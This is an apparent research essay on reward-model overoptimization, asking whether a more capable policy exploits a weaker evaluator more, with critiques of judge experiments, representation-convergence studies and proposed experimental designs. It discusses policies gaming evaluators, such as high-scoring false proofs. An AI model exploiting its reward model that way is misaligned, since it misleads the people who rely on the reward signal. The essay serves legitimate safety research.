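DeepSeek's chat model answered questions using one of 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o compared each answer with one DeepSeek had written using the step-by-step strategy. The chosen strategy's weight, which affected how often the system would choose it again, rose by 8% if its answer won and fell by 4% otherwise. Liu found that the weights became 3.2 times as concentrated as when DeepSeek judged its own answers, with 48.4% of the weight on the step-by-step strategy.

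Concentration on one strategy doesn't by itself show a gap between proxy and gold reward, because that strategy might have been the best. The design also favours the step-by-step strategy, which was both the baseline and one of the 11 candidates. Under the rule as written, it wins whenever the system compares it with itself. Most of the visual tasks, including all those in the main comparison, used text descriptions instead of images. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-4o as the judge also changes the judge's training and preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

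The main result comes from only 16 rounds, and one of the reported weights, 48.4%, is too high for the procedure described. Each strategy starts with a weight of 1/11, or 9.1%. Even if one strategy won all 16 rounds, its weight would reach only 1.08¹⁶ / (1.08¹⁶ + 10), or 25.5%, so either the description or the reported figure must be wrong. Later runs were larger, with up to 30 repetitions, but they measured whether preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual ones. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a difference between policy and evaluator worsens overoptimization.

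### Whether capable systems come to share concepts

The prediction also depends on a more capable policy acquiring concepts its evaluator lacks. If systems that model the world well tend to learn the same concepts, a more capable policy might gain few distinctions that people or other capable models couldn't express.

If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a mismatch between the concepts of a more capable policy and those of its human labellers is less likely. The hypothesis doesn't make a mismatch with a small reward model less likely, because it is about concepts that capable systems tend to find, and a reward model with a few million parameters may not have found them.

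Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks get better at more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they took a set of inputs and checked whether each input had the same nearest neighbours in both. More capable vision models were more similar to one another, and language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models.

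The similarity between language and vision models was still low, at about 0.16 out of 1, meaning they shared roughly one nearest neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 reflects noise or real differences. An average over ordinary inputs is also weak evidence about the rare distinctions that optimization might exploit. For example, two networks could classify photographs of dogs the same way but differ on which citations support a claim.

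Later evidence on whether models' representations converge is mixed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text representations from one model to another without any matched examples, which would be hard if the models had little structure in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are near neighbours.

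If capable models converged completely on the same concepts, an evaluator as capable as the policy would have most of the policy's concepts, so a mismatch would be unlikely. But a weaker evaluator that stayed fixed would fall further behind as policies improved. Convergence might therefore explain why better judges were harder to fool in Wang's experiment, though their greater skill at checking arithmetic explains it just as well.

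#### Teaching people a machine's concepts

A study of chess provides rare evidence about concepts that a machine has and human experts may lack. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that corresponded to concepts. They kept the concepts that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with the moves AlphaZero chose. All four grandmasters did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

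This suggests that a real gap in concepts can exist and that people can partly close it by studying examples. It supports teaching labellers the missing concepts, even when no human expert had them beforehand. But the researchers had discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The study also had only four players, and because it had no comparison group, some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions.

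The grandmasters also learned to find good moves, which is different from detecting bad moves that look good. A frozen reward model can't learn from examples until developers retrain it. If the policy acquires a useful new concept in the meantime, the chess result gives no reason to expect the reward model to recognise it.

### Matching optimization pressure

None of these experiments varies the capability of policy and evaluator separately while holding optimization pressure constant. A better design would train several sizes of policy against several sizes of evaluator, including evaluators much weaker and much stronger than the policies. Researchers would record KL divergence, proxy reward and gold reward throughout training, then test whether capability still predicts the gap among policies with the same KL divergence and proxy reward.

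Comparing policies at equal KL divergence isn't enough to isolate the effect of a gap in concepts, because more capable policies also search better. Suppose a convincing but false proof gets a high score. A small policy writes it one time in 1,000 and a larger one writes it one time in 50, although both represent its flaw equally well. With a KL budget of 2 nats, the small policy can raise the proof's share of its responses to about 39% and the larger one to about 67%. The larger policy therefore does more damage at equal KL divergence without having any extra concept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that larger policies may be able to increase reward with a smaller KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

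Matching policies only on proxy reward causes the opposite problem, because a more capable policy can earn more of that reward by giving better responses. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing prompts on which all the policies start with about the same gold reward. They should also train each evaluator on equal numbers of responses from every policy. Otherwise, a larger policy's responses might differ more from the labeled responses from the start, and researchers would mistake the effect of poor coverage for an effect of capability.

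Researchers could test whether search explains any remaining difference by giving weaker policies more attempts. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a small policy might need 5,000 responses to find an exploit that a larger one finds in 250. If the gaps are then equal at the same proxy reward, the larger policy's advantage was probably that it needed fewer attempts to find the exploit.

| Result after matching KL divergence and proxy reward | Most likely explanation |
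|---|---|
| The policy's capability doesn't predict the gap | Coverage, or an error that all the policies can exploit |
| Abler policies have wider gaps until weaker ones get more attempts | Better search |
| Abler policies have wider gaps even then, but only with weaker evaluators | A mismatch in concepts, or evaluators that lack the skill to check the answers |
| Only the evaluator's capability predicts the gap | Evaluators that generalize better, check better or have more concepts |

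Wang's results suggest that such an experiment would have to be large. Wang's 42 training runs covered two policy sizes, and the evaluator's own skill was too closely related to its advantage over the policy to separate the two. Testing four policy sizes with four evaluator sizes, with four runs of each combination, would take 64 runs.

The gold standard would also have to recognise the damage the most capable policy can do. A larger reward model might miss some of it because it shares blind spots with that policy or with the evaluator. Tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs, avoid this problem. The evaluator would see only an informal version of each proof, and the gold reward would come from the computer's check of the formal version.
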